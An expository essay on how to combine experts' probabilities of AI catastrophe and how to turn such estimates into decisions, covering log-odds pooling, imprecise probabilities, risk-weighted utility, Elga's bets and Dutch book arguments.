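Averaging log-odds one event at a time violates additivity, because the pooled probabilities of the two catastrophes add up to about 8%, while the pooled probability of "either" is 10%. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, including "neither", and rescale the three results to add up to 100%. This restores additivity, but it puts the total risk at 8.2% even though both experts said 10%. A geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean wherever experts disagree. These two disagree about each catastrophe but agree about "neither", so rescaling moves probability towards "neither". Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar example in which two people both give no rain a 50% chance but disagree about heavy and light rain, and the pooled chance of no rain is 52%.

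Readers of a survey that publishes median probabilities cannot add them up, even for mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose three experts give extinction 9%, 1% and 1%, and disempowerment without extinction 1%, 9% and 1%. The median is 1% for each catastrophe but 10% for "either".

### What the theorems require

Kevin McConway's 1981 marginalisation condition says that pooling opinions on a detailed list of outcomes and then merging some of the outcomes must give the same result as merging them first and then pooling. Suppose one survey team pools opinions on extinction and disempowerment separately and adds the results, while another asks only about "catastrophe", meaning either outcome. Under marginalisation, both teams get the same probability. As Elkin and Pettigrew note, the condition is equivalent to requiring that the group's probability for an event depend only on the experts' probabilities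 for that event.

McConway, and independently János Aczél and Carl Wagner, proved that the weighted mean is the only rule that satisfies marginalisation, always returns a probability and keeps any figure on which all the experts agree. The table shows why. Let G(8, 2) be the group's figure for an event to which A gives 8% and B gives 2%. Additivity and agreement on the total require

G(8, 2) + G(2, 8) = G(10, 10) = 10.

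If the rule treats the experts alike, the two terms on the left are equal, so each is 5. In general, additivity makes G a weighted sum of the experts' figures, by the same reasoning that made precise prices linear. Unanimity makes the weights add up to 1.

The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the log-odds average also satisfies every condition, so a survey about one event cannot reveal the difference between it and the linear average. The classic theorems also assume that experts have a probability for every combination of the events, which few surveys ask for. Dietrich and List drop that assumption in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (2014) and study lists of events that omit some combinations.

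Another advantage of log-odds averaging is that it gives the same answer whether we update on new evidence before or after combining the estimates. Suppose expert A thinks rapid AI progress has a probability of 80% and would bring a 50% risk of extinction, while expert B says 20% and 10%. Then rapid progress happens. If both experts update and we take the mean, the risk is 30%. If we take the mean of their original opinions and then update, it is 42%. Log-odds averaging over all the outcomes gives 25% in either order.

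A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating each expert's probabilities on shared evidence and then pooling them gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. The evidence can be anything that makes some outcomes more likely relative to others, and need not rule any outcome out. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that if the pooled probability of each outcome depends only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome, apart from a final rescaling, an externally Bayesian rule has to be a weighted geometric mean.

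Weighted means are almost never externally Bayesian. Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that the order of pooling and updating makes no difference only if one expert has all the weight, the experts agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the risk given the evidence. Since any ordinary rule that satisfies marginalisation and preserves unanimous figures must be a weighted mean, no such rule can also be externally Bayesian in general and give more than one expert a say.

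Elkin and Pettigrew argue that this may not be a flaw in the mean. Expert A considered rapid progress much more likely than B did, so once it happens, A has the better record and deserves more weight. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that pooling first and then updating gives A that extra weight, because it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability they gave to the evidence. Here A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the pooled estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. This seems a good reply, as long as we do not reset the weights to be equal after every piece of news.

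One drawback of the mean is that it can make two claims dependent even when every expert thinks they are independent. Suppose expert A gives each of two claims a probability of 0.8, expert B gives each 0.2, and both think the claims are independent. The mean probability is 0.5 for each claim, but the mean probability that both are true is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, not the 0.25 that independence would require, so under the group's estimate each claim is evidence for the other.

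### Keeping every opinion

All these difficulties come from demanding one probability. If the group's opinion is instead the set of its experts' distributions, it satisfies every condition on Elkin and Pettigrew's list, including versions of the ones above. For example, after rapid progress the group's range for extinction is 10% to 50% whether we pool before or after updating. Adding every weighted mean of the experts' distributions to the set also works, except that it brings back the unwanted connections between independent claims.

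Keeping the range also ensures that the group makes no trade that any of its experts expects to lose money on. Suppose three experts estimate the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, and a contract pays 1 if catastrophe occurs. A group that trades at the mean will buy the contract for 0.20, though the first expert thinks it is worth only 0.01, or sell it for 0.21, though the third thinks it is worth 0.50. A group that keeps the range buys only at 0.01 or less and sells only at 0.50 or more.

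But the group may hardly ever trade. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that one expert with an unsupported, extreme opinion can stretch the range to something like 1% to 99%, and the rule can't give that expert less weight. They see no settled solution. Leaving the expert out only replaces this problem with the problem of deciding who counts as an expert.

### Pooling the gambles that experts accept

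Casanova, Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Joint desirability foundations of social choice and opinion pooling* (2021), start from bets instead of probabilities. Each expert has a set of desirable gambles that is coherent in the linear sense, and a pooling rule turns these sets into one coherent set for the group. They argue that rationality requires unanimity, meaning that the group must accept any gamble that every expert accepts.

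The simplest such rule, like the committee described earlier, accepts only what every expert accepts. For experts A and B above, it gives an exact price of 0.10 for a contract on "either" and a range of 0.02 to 0.08 for each catastrophe. Casanova and colleagues show that, in their framework, a democratic group must endorse only the opinions that all its members share, so it must leave some questions undecided.

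If the group must decide every question and respect unanimity, it has to use a mean of the experts' probabilities. Averaging log-odds can violate unanimity. Suppose a contract pays 1 if either of two outcomes occurs, and its price is 0.09. Both experts would buy it because they value it at 0.10, but a group that averages log-odds over all three outcomes (the two and "neither") values it at 0.082 and refuses.

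These results rely on the linear theory. Miranda and Zaffalon left the pooling of nonlinear sets to future work, and the problem still appears to be open, although part of it is easy. If all the experts use the same closure operator, the gambles they all accept form a coherent set under that operator. This is because anything that follows from the shared gambles also follows from each expert's own set, so every expert already accepts it.

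If a group's exact prices need not be additive, unanimity no longer forces the group to use a mean. For example, an odd number of experts with ordinary probabilities can price every gamble at the median of their expectations. Like the midpoint of a range, this price is monotone, shifts by any constant added to the gamble, and changes sign when the gamble does, so it is a precise prevision when dominance is the only rule. The group also accepts every gamble that has a positive expectation for all its members.

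In effect, this group takes a majority vote on each bet. Of the three experts whose medians were 1%, 1% and 10%, two would sell a contract on extinction for 0.02 and two would sell one on disempowerment for 0.02, but only one would sell both for 0.04. The group accepts each trade but not the pair, which violates additivity even though every member's own prices are linear. A survey's published medians can violate additivity in the same way, so they may not represent a single coherent set of opinions.

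### One person, several models

A person may also be torn between several models of how AI will develop. If they can give each model a probability, they don't need a pooling rule, because the law of total probability settles the matter:

P(catastrophe) = the sum of P(model) × P(catastrophe if the model is right).

Someone who thinks three models are equally likely, and that they imply risks of 1%, 10% and 50%, should therefore estimate the risk at 20.3%. In 300 such situations, 100 for each model, we would expect 1 + 10 + 50 = 61 catastrophes. An answer of 9.4% would be a mistake here, even if it were a good summary of three experts' estimates. An expert's estimate should reflect everything they know, including other people's views, whereas each model's figure holds only if that model is right.

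The law of total probability is a form of additivity. It divides a catastrophe into "catastrophe and the first model is right", "catastrophe and the second model is right" and so on, and adds up their probabilities. It applies to anyone whose estimates are probabilities, but not to someone with precise, nonlinear prices.

The mean still discards information. Suppose someone thinks that the risk is either zero or 20% a year, with equal probability. Their estimate for the first year is 10%. If they applied 10% to every year, they would give humanity a 35% chance of surviving ten years. The right figure is 55%, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the risk is zero.

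### Arguments that might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply total probability to the chance that a risk assessment is mistaken. If a report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

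Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

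They add that the correction matters little for moderate estimates, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That is true when a flaw is very unlikely, but arguments about future AI are much less secure than calculations in physics, so the correction can matter a great deal, in either direction. For example, when an argument for a 10% risk has a 30% chance of being flawed, the total risk is 19% if the risk given a flaw is 40%, and 7.3% if it is 1%.

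It also makes very low estimates hard to defend. Someone may have an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, and the argument may seem conclusive, but they may still think it has a 5% chance of being flawed. If they would put the risk at 10% in that case, their estimate should be 0.5% rather than 0. A second, independent argument would lower that figure. Someone with no idea what the risk would be if the first argument failed would get only a range from the formula, from 0 to 5%.

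### Multiplying uncertain steps

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, reached a much lower estimate by averaging differently. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps towards a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. The steps include safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and AI gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives a risk of 18.7%. When asked for the overall risk directly, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

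Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each drew one answer at random for each step, usually from six different people, and multiplied them. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. More than half of the simulated risks were below 3%. Bates averaged the log-odds of all 5,000 risks and offered the equivalent probability, 1.6%, as the best estimate.

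If each simulation represents a way the world might be, the law of total probability requires the mean instead, which was 9.65%. On this reading, 1.6% must be too low, because about 7.6% of the simulations had a risk above 35%, and these alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7%. Bates replied that neither average is a good substitute for the full distribution, and that log-odds are a sensible default for combining forecasts. That is fair if the aim is to summarise opinions, but the essay also describes the simulations as worlds we might live in, and only the mean gives the probability of catastrophe across those worlds.

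Mixing different people's answers causes a separate problem. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall risks are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If we instead draw each step's answer at random from the two respondents, the mean risk is only 2.6%, because most draws include several of the pessimist's high answers and several of the optimist's low ones. This treats a general disagreement about AI as six unrelated ones. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers, the mean risk was about 17%, so mixing had removed nearly half of the mean risk.

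The list of steps also lowers the estimate, because catastrophe requires all six and the model includes no other way for it to happen. A list of safeguards would raise the estimate. If survival required six independent safeguards to hold, each with a probability of 90%, the risk of catastrophe would be 47%.

These objections do not affect the essay's less dramatic point, which is that a person can believe both that the risk is probably below 3% and that the probability of catastrophe is nearly 10%, because a few very dangerous possibilities account for most of the total. Bates recommends research into which kind of world we live in, especially into whether people could contain an AI system that tried to seize power. Two people may disagree completely about this and still both say 10%. One may think every plausible model implies about 10%, while the other thinks there is a one in ten chance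 that catastrophe is almost certain.

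## From a risk number to a decision

Suppose a government accepts that an AI catastrophe has a probability of exactly 5%. It still has to decide how much weight to give a 5% chance of disaster against a certain loss. Suppose the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units of utility, and the government could halve its probability with a safeguard that is certain to lose 30 units. If large losses are disproportionately bad, the 1,000 already includes that, because it is measured in utility.

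Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. With the safeguard, it is 30 + 0.025 × 1,000 = 55. A government that minimises expected loss therefore rejects the safeguard. At a probability of *p*, the safeguard saves 500*p* and costs 30, so this government would buy it only if *p* exceeded 6%. The expert panel's median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% if AI progress is slow, which is below that threshold, and 10% if it is rapid, which is above it.

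### Giving bad outcomes more weight

There is a second way to calculate expected utility, which the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) writes out. List the possible utilities from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₖ. Then start with the worst and add each improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well:

*u*₁ + P(at least *u*₂) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + P(at least *u*ₖ) × (*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁).

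Without the safeguard this gives −1,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = −50, and with it −1,030 + 0.975 × 1,000 = −55, as before.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility replaces each probability *p* in this formula with *r*(*p*), where the risk function *r* rises from 0 at *p* = 0 to 1 at *p* = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that are less than certain count for less than their probability. The two options now come out as

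- without the safeguard: −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,000 = −97.5;
- with the safeguard: −1,030 + 0.975² × 1,000 ≈ −79.4.

So this government buys the safeguard. It still believes the risk is 5%, but it gives the catastrophe a weight of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% in its decision. The safeguard costs 30 and reduces that weight to 4.94%, a reduction worth 48 to the government. With this risk function, the government would buy the safeguard at any probability above about 3.1%.

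Risk weighting doesn't always make safeguards more attractive. If the catastrophe were certain without the safeguard, halving its probability would save 500 in expectation. A government that squares probabilities would value that reduction at only 250, because it counts a 50% chance of survival as 25%.

Both formulas are special cases of the Choquet integral, which uses a capacity in place of a probability. A capacity assigns every event a weight between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and never assigns an event less weight than any of its parts. The Choquet integral of a gamble is the formula above with the capacity of "at least *u*ⱼ" in place of its probability. A capacity need not be additive, but if it is, the integral is an ordinary expectation. In rank-dependent utility, which economists developed before Buchak's theory, the capacity is an increasing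 function of a probability. Risk-weighted utility has the same form, but Buchak applies it to a person's own degrees of belief and defends it as rational.

Conditional value at risk, a measure that banks and insurers use, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Without the safeguard, half of the worst 10% of cases are catastrophes with a loss of 1,000 and the other half have no loss, so the average loss is 500. With it, a quarter are catastrophes with a loss of 1,030 and the rest have a loss of 30, so the average is 280. On this measure the government should buy the safeguard. In the worst 1% of cases, however, there is a catastrophe with or without the safeguard, so buying it only raises the average loss from 1,000 to 1,030. Extreme caution can therefore lead to the same choice as no special caution, which is not to buy the safeguard.

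### Decisions with a range of probabilities

Now suppose the government leaves open any probability from 2% to 40%, and the safeguard would halve the probability, whatever it is. Expected utility then ranges from −400 to −20 without the safeguard and from −230 to −40 with it.

Under the worst-case rule, or Γ-maximin, the government chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Since −230 is better than −400, the government buys the safeguard. The bottom of the range doesn't affect this decision, even if it is 0. Under Hurwicz's rule, which mixes the worst and best ends of the range, the government would buy the safeguard if its pessimism index was above about 0.105.

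Other rules allow a choice. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, gives definitions of the main ones:

- Maximality permits an option if, for each alternative, some probability in the range makes the option at least as good as that alternative.
- E-admissibility permits an option if a single probability in the range makes it at least as good as all the alternatives at once.

At 2%, going without is better (−20 against −40). At 40%, the safeguard is better (−230 against −400). Both rules therefore permit either choice.

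Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the government could also buy a half-measure that costs 16 and cuts the probability by a quarter. The half-measure is better than doing nothing if the probability is above 6.4%, and better than the full safeguard if the probability is below 5.6%. Maximality permits it, since each alternative is worse than it at some probability. But E-admissibility rules it out, because no probability makes it the best of the three. E-admissibility seems to give the better verdict here, because tossing a coin between the full safeguard and nothing would reduce the risk by the same amount, on average, at an expected cost of 15.

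Interval dominance is looser still. It rules out an option only if the option's highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. A useless device that costs 5 and leaves the risk unchanged would pass this test because its range of −405 to −25 overlaps with the others. Yet buying it is worse than doing nothing at every probability.

| Rule | Probability | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Decision | What the rule changes |
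|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 5% | −50 | −55 | Refuse | Nothing |
| Risk-weighted utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 5% | −97.5 | −79.4 | Buy | The weighting |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | 5% | −500 | −280 | Buy | The weighting |
| Worst-case rule | 2% to 40% | −400 | −230 | Buy | The probability |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | 2% to 40% | −400 to −20 | −230 to −40 | Either | The ordering |

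Rank-dependent utility belongs with risk-weighted utility in this table. A Choquet integral changes the weighting if its capacity is derived from a probability; otherwise, the capacity replaces the probability.

Each change gives up part of the usual case for expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must act as if they maximise expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires that a person can rank any two options. Another requires, roughly, that whatever two options have in common does not affect how a person ranks them. Maximality drops completeness, while risk weighting and the worst-case rule drop the second axiom.

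We also can't infer a government's probability from its decision. A government that buys the safeguard may have a probability above 6% and minimise expected loss, have one above 3.1% and square probabilities, or have a range that extends above 6% and plan for the highest probability in it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A government that minimises expected loss can have its decisions dominated by very unlikely events. If the catastrophe cost a trillion instead of 1,000, it would be worth paying 30 to halve a probability of one in ten billion, even though nobody can tell such a probability from zero. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), makes this objection to putting extinction risk into expected-value calculations. The problem is usually called Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance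 of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

One reply is to put an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Another is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The second reply makes decisions depend on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose a government ignores any probability below one in a million, and there are a thousand separate ways for a catastrophe to happen, each with a probability of one in two million. The government would ignore every one of them, even though their combined risk is about one in 2,000.

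Risk weighting doesn't help with vast losses, because squaring the chance of survival roughly doubles the weight of a very small risk. It does help with vast gains, such as the mugger's reward, because it shrinks a small chance of winning to almost nothing.

The objection is weak against most published estimates of AI risk, because a 5% chance is far larger than one in ten billion. It is stronger against individual contributions. A donor who believes their gift lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is relying on a tiny probability, even if extinction itself is fairly likely.

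The Cosmos Institute recommends that governments act without a headline number, as it says they do for pandemics. They can fund a portfolio of approaches, set thresholds for observable harms, begin with the cheapest reversible measures and spend more only once milestones are met. This is sensible advice, but a government still has to decide whether a safeguard that costs 30 is worth adopting. If it otherwise minimises expected loss, turning the safeguard down amounts to judging that the risk is below 6%.

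### What would a planner pay?

The most detailed attempt to put a price on p(doom) uses ordinary expected utility. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who must decide whether to develop AI that takes over the running of the economy. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With one, it grows by perhaps 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that humanity dies at once, which counts as zero. If W₀ is the value of the first future and W₁ the value of the second without the risk, the planner accepts the gamble as long as

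(1 − *p*) × W₁ ≥ W₀.

The probability enters this formula linearly. All the planner's caution comes from the utility function, which determines how much extra consumption is worth.

The answer depends heavily on that function. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, it has no upper limit, and the planner tolerates a 45% chance of extinction (at a discount rate of 3% a year). With a somewhat more curved function, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, utility has an upper limit and the planner tolerates only a 0.28% chance. An upper limit on utility, which is one of the replies to Pascal's mugging, thus makes this planner far more cautious, because growth can then add little utility to offset the loss from extinction.

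They also ask what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even with logarithmic utility, the answer is 87.5%. Their tables imply that the safe future, spread evenly over time, is worth about 20.8 units of log consumption a year. A 10% risk removes a tenth of that in expectation, or 2.08 units. Giving up 87.5% of consumption lowers its logarithm by the same amount, because *e*^(−2.08) is about 12.5%. A planner who also squared probabilities, as in Buchak's theory, would give up about 98%, and would tolerate a 26% chance of extinction rather than 45%.

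Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety. They seem right that it should spend more, but their exact figures are less reliable. Their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth no more than extinction. If it were only 100 times that level, the planner with the more curved utility function would tolerate a risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%. But the planner with logarithmic utility would still pay 77% of consumption to remove a 10% risk, so the case for spending more still holds. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the risk completely, whereas a real government would be buying something more like our safeguard, whose effect is uncertain.

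### The sure-thing principle

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a treaty will ban the dangerous technology. If it passes, there will be no catastrophe, and the government will get its 30 back if it has bought the safeguard. If it fails, the government faces the same choice as before, with a 5% risk. Under the sure-thing principle, one version of the axiom about what options have in common, the treaty should not affect the government's choice. Both options lead to the same result if the treaty passes, so the government should consider only what happens if it fails.

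A government that minimises expected loss obeys this principle. Its losses shrink to 10 without the safeguard and 11 with it, and it still refuses. The government that squares probabilities violates the principle. Its utilities are now

- without the safeguard: −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9;
- with the safeguard: −1,030 + 0.995² × 1,000 + 0.8² × 30 ≈ −20.8.

It refuses the safeguard it would have bought without the treaty. Without the treaty, the best result the safeguard could bring was paying 30 and avoiding catastrophe. With the treaty, paying the 30 is one of the unlikely bad outcomes, so risk weighting magnifies the cost of the safeguard as well as the loss from the catastrophe.

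The Allais preferences, which Miranda and Zaffalon reproduce with exact nonlinear prices, violate the same principle. Defenders of risk weighting reply that people can reasonably care about a gamble as a whole, including its worst outcome and how far apart its outcomes are. These features can't be seen by looking at one state at a time. Whether 30 is a tolerable premium can therefore depend on what else might happen.

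The harder problem is that the government's preference can change over time. If it decides before the vote on the treaty, it plans to go without the safeguard, but if the treaty then fails, it wants to buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proof by Peter Hammond that people who depart from expected utility will either be inconsistent over time in this way or judge their choices by something other than the consequences. This may not matter for a single decision, but AI policy is a long series of decisions. A government that expects to change its mind would have to bind itself in advance or plan around its future choices.

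### Elga's bets

Rules that leave several options open face a different objection, about sequences of choices. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes someone who is offered two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming and does not change their opinion about H between them.

| | H is true | H is false |
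|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

Anyone who accepts both bets gains 5 for certain. A person with an exact probability for H will always accept at least one, because A is favourable if the probability is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. For someone whose probability ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from −5 to 12.5, and that of B from −7.5 to 10. If they apply maximality or E-admissibility to each bet separately, they may refuse both and gain nothing, when they could have had 5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that rational people have exact probabilities.

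Elga considers several replies. A person could bet according to the midpoint of their range, 45%, and would then accept both bets. But this gives them an exact price for every bet on H, and Elga asks why they would need a range if the evidence can justify exact prices. Alternatively, refusing A might narrow their range to between 60% and 80%, which would lead them to accept B. Elga objects that refusing a bet is not evidence about H, just as putting on a raincoat is not evidence of rain.

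Or perhaps someone who refuses A should plan to accept B, or should avoid irrational sequences of choices as well as irrational single choices. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or was never offered it. He argues that rationality therefore cannot require her to accept B after refusing A but leave her free to refuse B if she was never offered A.

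### Answers to Elga

A person who follows the worst-case rule will accept both bets if they think ahead, which answers the objection. If they have already accepted A, adding B guarantees a total of 5, while stopping at A has a worst expected value of −5, so they would accept B. If they have refused A, B alone has a worst expected value of −7.5, so they would refuse it too and get 0. They can foresee this, so they accept A to get 5 rather than 0. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich made this point, and *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) concedes it. Chandler proves that the answer works for any range of probabilities, provided that people know their own opinions, remember their choices and expect to remain rational.

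But people who follow the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose somebody has no idea how likely H is, so their range is 0 to 1. A bet pays 15 if a fair coin matches H (heads if H is true, tails if H is false) and loses 10 otherwise. The chance of a match is one half whatever the probability of H, so the bet is worth 2.5. If they see the coin first, winning depends only on H, so the worst expected value is −10 and they refuse the bet. They would therefore pay up to 2.5 to avoid seeing the coin before they decide. A government that followed this rule could have a reason to avoid research into AI risk, which is a serious drawback when research is among the main things it could fund.

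E-admissibility and maximality permit even a person who thinks ahead to refuse both bets. Chandler considers someone who allows only two probabilities for H, 0 and 1, and who thinks they are equally likely to accept or refuse B later. If H is true, refusing A is worth 7.5 on average and accepting it is worth −2.5, so both rules permit refusal. When B is offered, both rules permit the person to refuse it too, because H might be false.

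Three philosophers have proposed rules that forbid refusing both bets but don't require always assuming the worst. Under Sarah Moss's rule, people identify with one probability in their range, act on it, and rarely switch to another. Under Susanna Rinard's, an act is definitely permissible only if it is permissible under every probability in the range, and refusing both bets is permissible under none of them. Under Rohan Sud's, people avoid any act that belongs to a sequence that would not be recommended under any single probability.

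*A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) tests these rules on Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. A person first chooses between betting on red and betting on blue, then, after the first marble is put back, chooses between "not red" and "not blue" for a second draw. Many people would pick red and then "not red". As explained earlier, no single probability supports both preferences, so this pattern is a mistake under all three rules. (Someone who thought blue exactly as likely as red would be indifferent, but a tiny bonus for blue would then make them choose it. The same bonus often wouldn't sway a person who dislikes unknown odds.) Yet the pattern is one of the main reasons for using ranges. The worst-case rule recommends it, since the worst expected values are 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against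 1/3 for "not blue".

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices without them. On their view, as Bradley reports it, a good decision rule must never force anyone into a sure loss, but it may allow one. Someone who follows E-admissibility never has to refuse both of Elga's bets.

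This seems right as a defence of ranges, but it is little help to a government that does end up refusing both bets. A government that knows two proposals are coming can avoid this by comparing packages: both bets, A alone, B alone and neither. "Neither" is worse than "both" at every probability, so even maximality rules it out.

### Choosing for the good of others

Many people who worry about AI risk are deciding how to do the most good with a fixed sum, and philosophers disagree about whether they should be cautious at all. Buchak argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that both risk avoidance and dislike of unknown odds can be good reasons to divide money between charities. Suppose each of two charities does either 1 or 2 units of good per 100 dollars, with equal and independent chances, and a donor has 200 dollars. The expected good is 3 however the donor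 divides the money. If the donor squares probabilities, giving everything to one charity is worth 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5, and splitting the money is worth 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 2.63. Snowden (2015) argues in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…* that altruists have no justification for risk aversion, and that a one-time donor should pick a single charity.

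People who agree that caution is appropriate may still disagree about what to be cautious about. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes a wish to avoid the worst states of the world, a wish to avoid making no difference or doing harm, and caution about unknown probabilities. The first two conflict in the case of the safeguard. At a risk of 5%, the safeguard has a 2.5% chance of averting the catastrophe, a gain of 970 after its cost, and a 97.5% chance of wasting 30. Someone who applies the probability-squaring risk function to the difference they make values the safeguard at −30 + 0.025² × 1,000 ≈ −29.4. They would refuse it, although the same function made it worth buying when applied to the state of the world.

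The worst-case rule has the same ambiguity. Over the range from 2% to 40%, buying the safeguard changes expected utility by between −20 and +170. A donor who judges the purchase by its worst-case change refuses, because it could lower expected utility by 20. A donor who compares worst-case expected utility with and without the safeguard accepts. Expected value avoids this conflict, because the expected difference between two options always equals the difference between their expected values.

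The long-run effects of our actions may be so uncertain that, for any two actions, each is better than the other under some probability in the range the evidence allows. Some philosophers and altruists draw the radical conclusion that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. In a July 2026 forum post that links to Elga's article and shares its title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Vasco Grilo replies that this argument relies on unsharp probabilities, which he, like Elga, rejects.

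Elga's article gives this reply less support than it seems to. His correction concedes that the argument does not rule out the worst-case rule, which ranks every pair of actions even when probabilities are vague. He also points out that requiring exact probabilities does not mean the evidence supports only one exact value. One adviser might rationally put the risk at exactly 2% and refuse the safeguard, while another with the same evidence puts it at exactly 40% and buys it. Each has an impartial reason for their choice, but a government that hears both still has to decide which adviser to follow.

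## Arguments over whether rational estimates must be linear

Suppose a forecaster will buy or sell contracts at exactly 0.15 for extinction, 0.15 for permanent disempowerment and 0.85 for neither, where each contract pays 1 if its outcome happens. These are the midpoint prices of the earlier forecaster, who put the total risk anywhere from 0 to 0.3. Exactly one of the three outcomes will happen, but the prices add up to 1.15. The forecaster also prices "either catastrophe" at 0.15. The nonlinear theory allows all these prices if dominance is the only rule. Is the forecaster irrational?

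### Buying all three contracts

A trader can sell the forecaster all three contracts for 1.15. Between them they pay exactly 1, so the forecaster loses 0.15 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many of them argue from it that rational degrees of belief must be probabilities. The argument has three premises:

- Someone whose degree of belief in a claim is *p* should pay *pS* for a bet that pays *S* if the claim is true.
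- Someone who should pay *x* for one bet and *y* for another should pay *x* + *y* for both.
- It is irrational to be open to trades that guarantee a loss when other prices would avoid it.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states the first two and notes that the second is sometimes called the Package Principle. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the laws of probability. For example, prices of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 would protect the forecaster from a guaranteed loss.

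The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives several reasons to doubt the third premise. The forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever trader. The same prices also make a sure gain possible, since anyone who sells all three contracts collects 1.15 and pays out 1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". This is a weak defence of the forecaster, because someone with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 could get the same sure gain without being open to the sure loss. They would sell at those prices too, since each price is higher than they think the contract is worth.

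Defenders of the Dutch book argument have a better answer to these doubts, that the loss only illustrates a fault that exists before anyone bets. Frank Ramsey, who mentioned Dutch books in passing in 1926, thought it absurd for a person's choice to depend on how the options are described. Armendt (1993) develops this reading in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*. He describes the fault as valuing one thing in two ways at once and calls it "divided-mind inconsistency". A contract on extinction together with one on disempowerment is the same as a contract on "either", because the payoffs match in every state.

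But the forecaster prices both the pair and the contract on "either" at 0.15. To show that this is inconsistent, we have to assume that the pair must be worth 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, which is the Package Principle again.

### Must a package cost the sum of its parts?

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that nothing in the idea of consistency requires this. Our forecaster will buy any one of the contracts at its listed price but will pay 1 for all three together. According to *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, there is likewise no clear reason why someone who cares about the net result of all their trades should make every trade in a Dutch book.

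In Armendt's example, you have two dollars and the bus home costs one, but you would rather take a six-dollar cab. You might risk a dollar to win six if a die lands on 6, and you might take the same bet on a 5. But you might refuse to take both bets together, since losing both would mean walking home.

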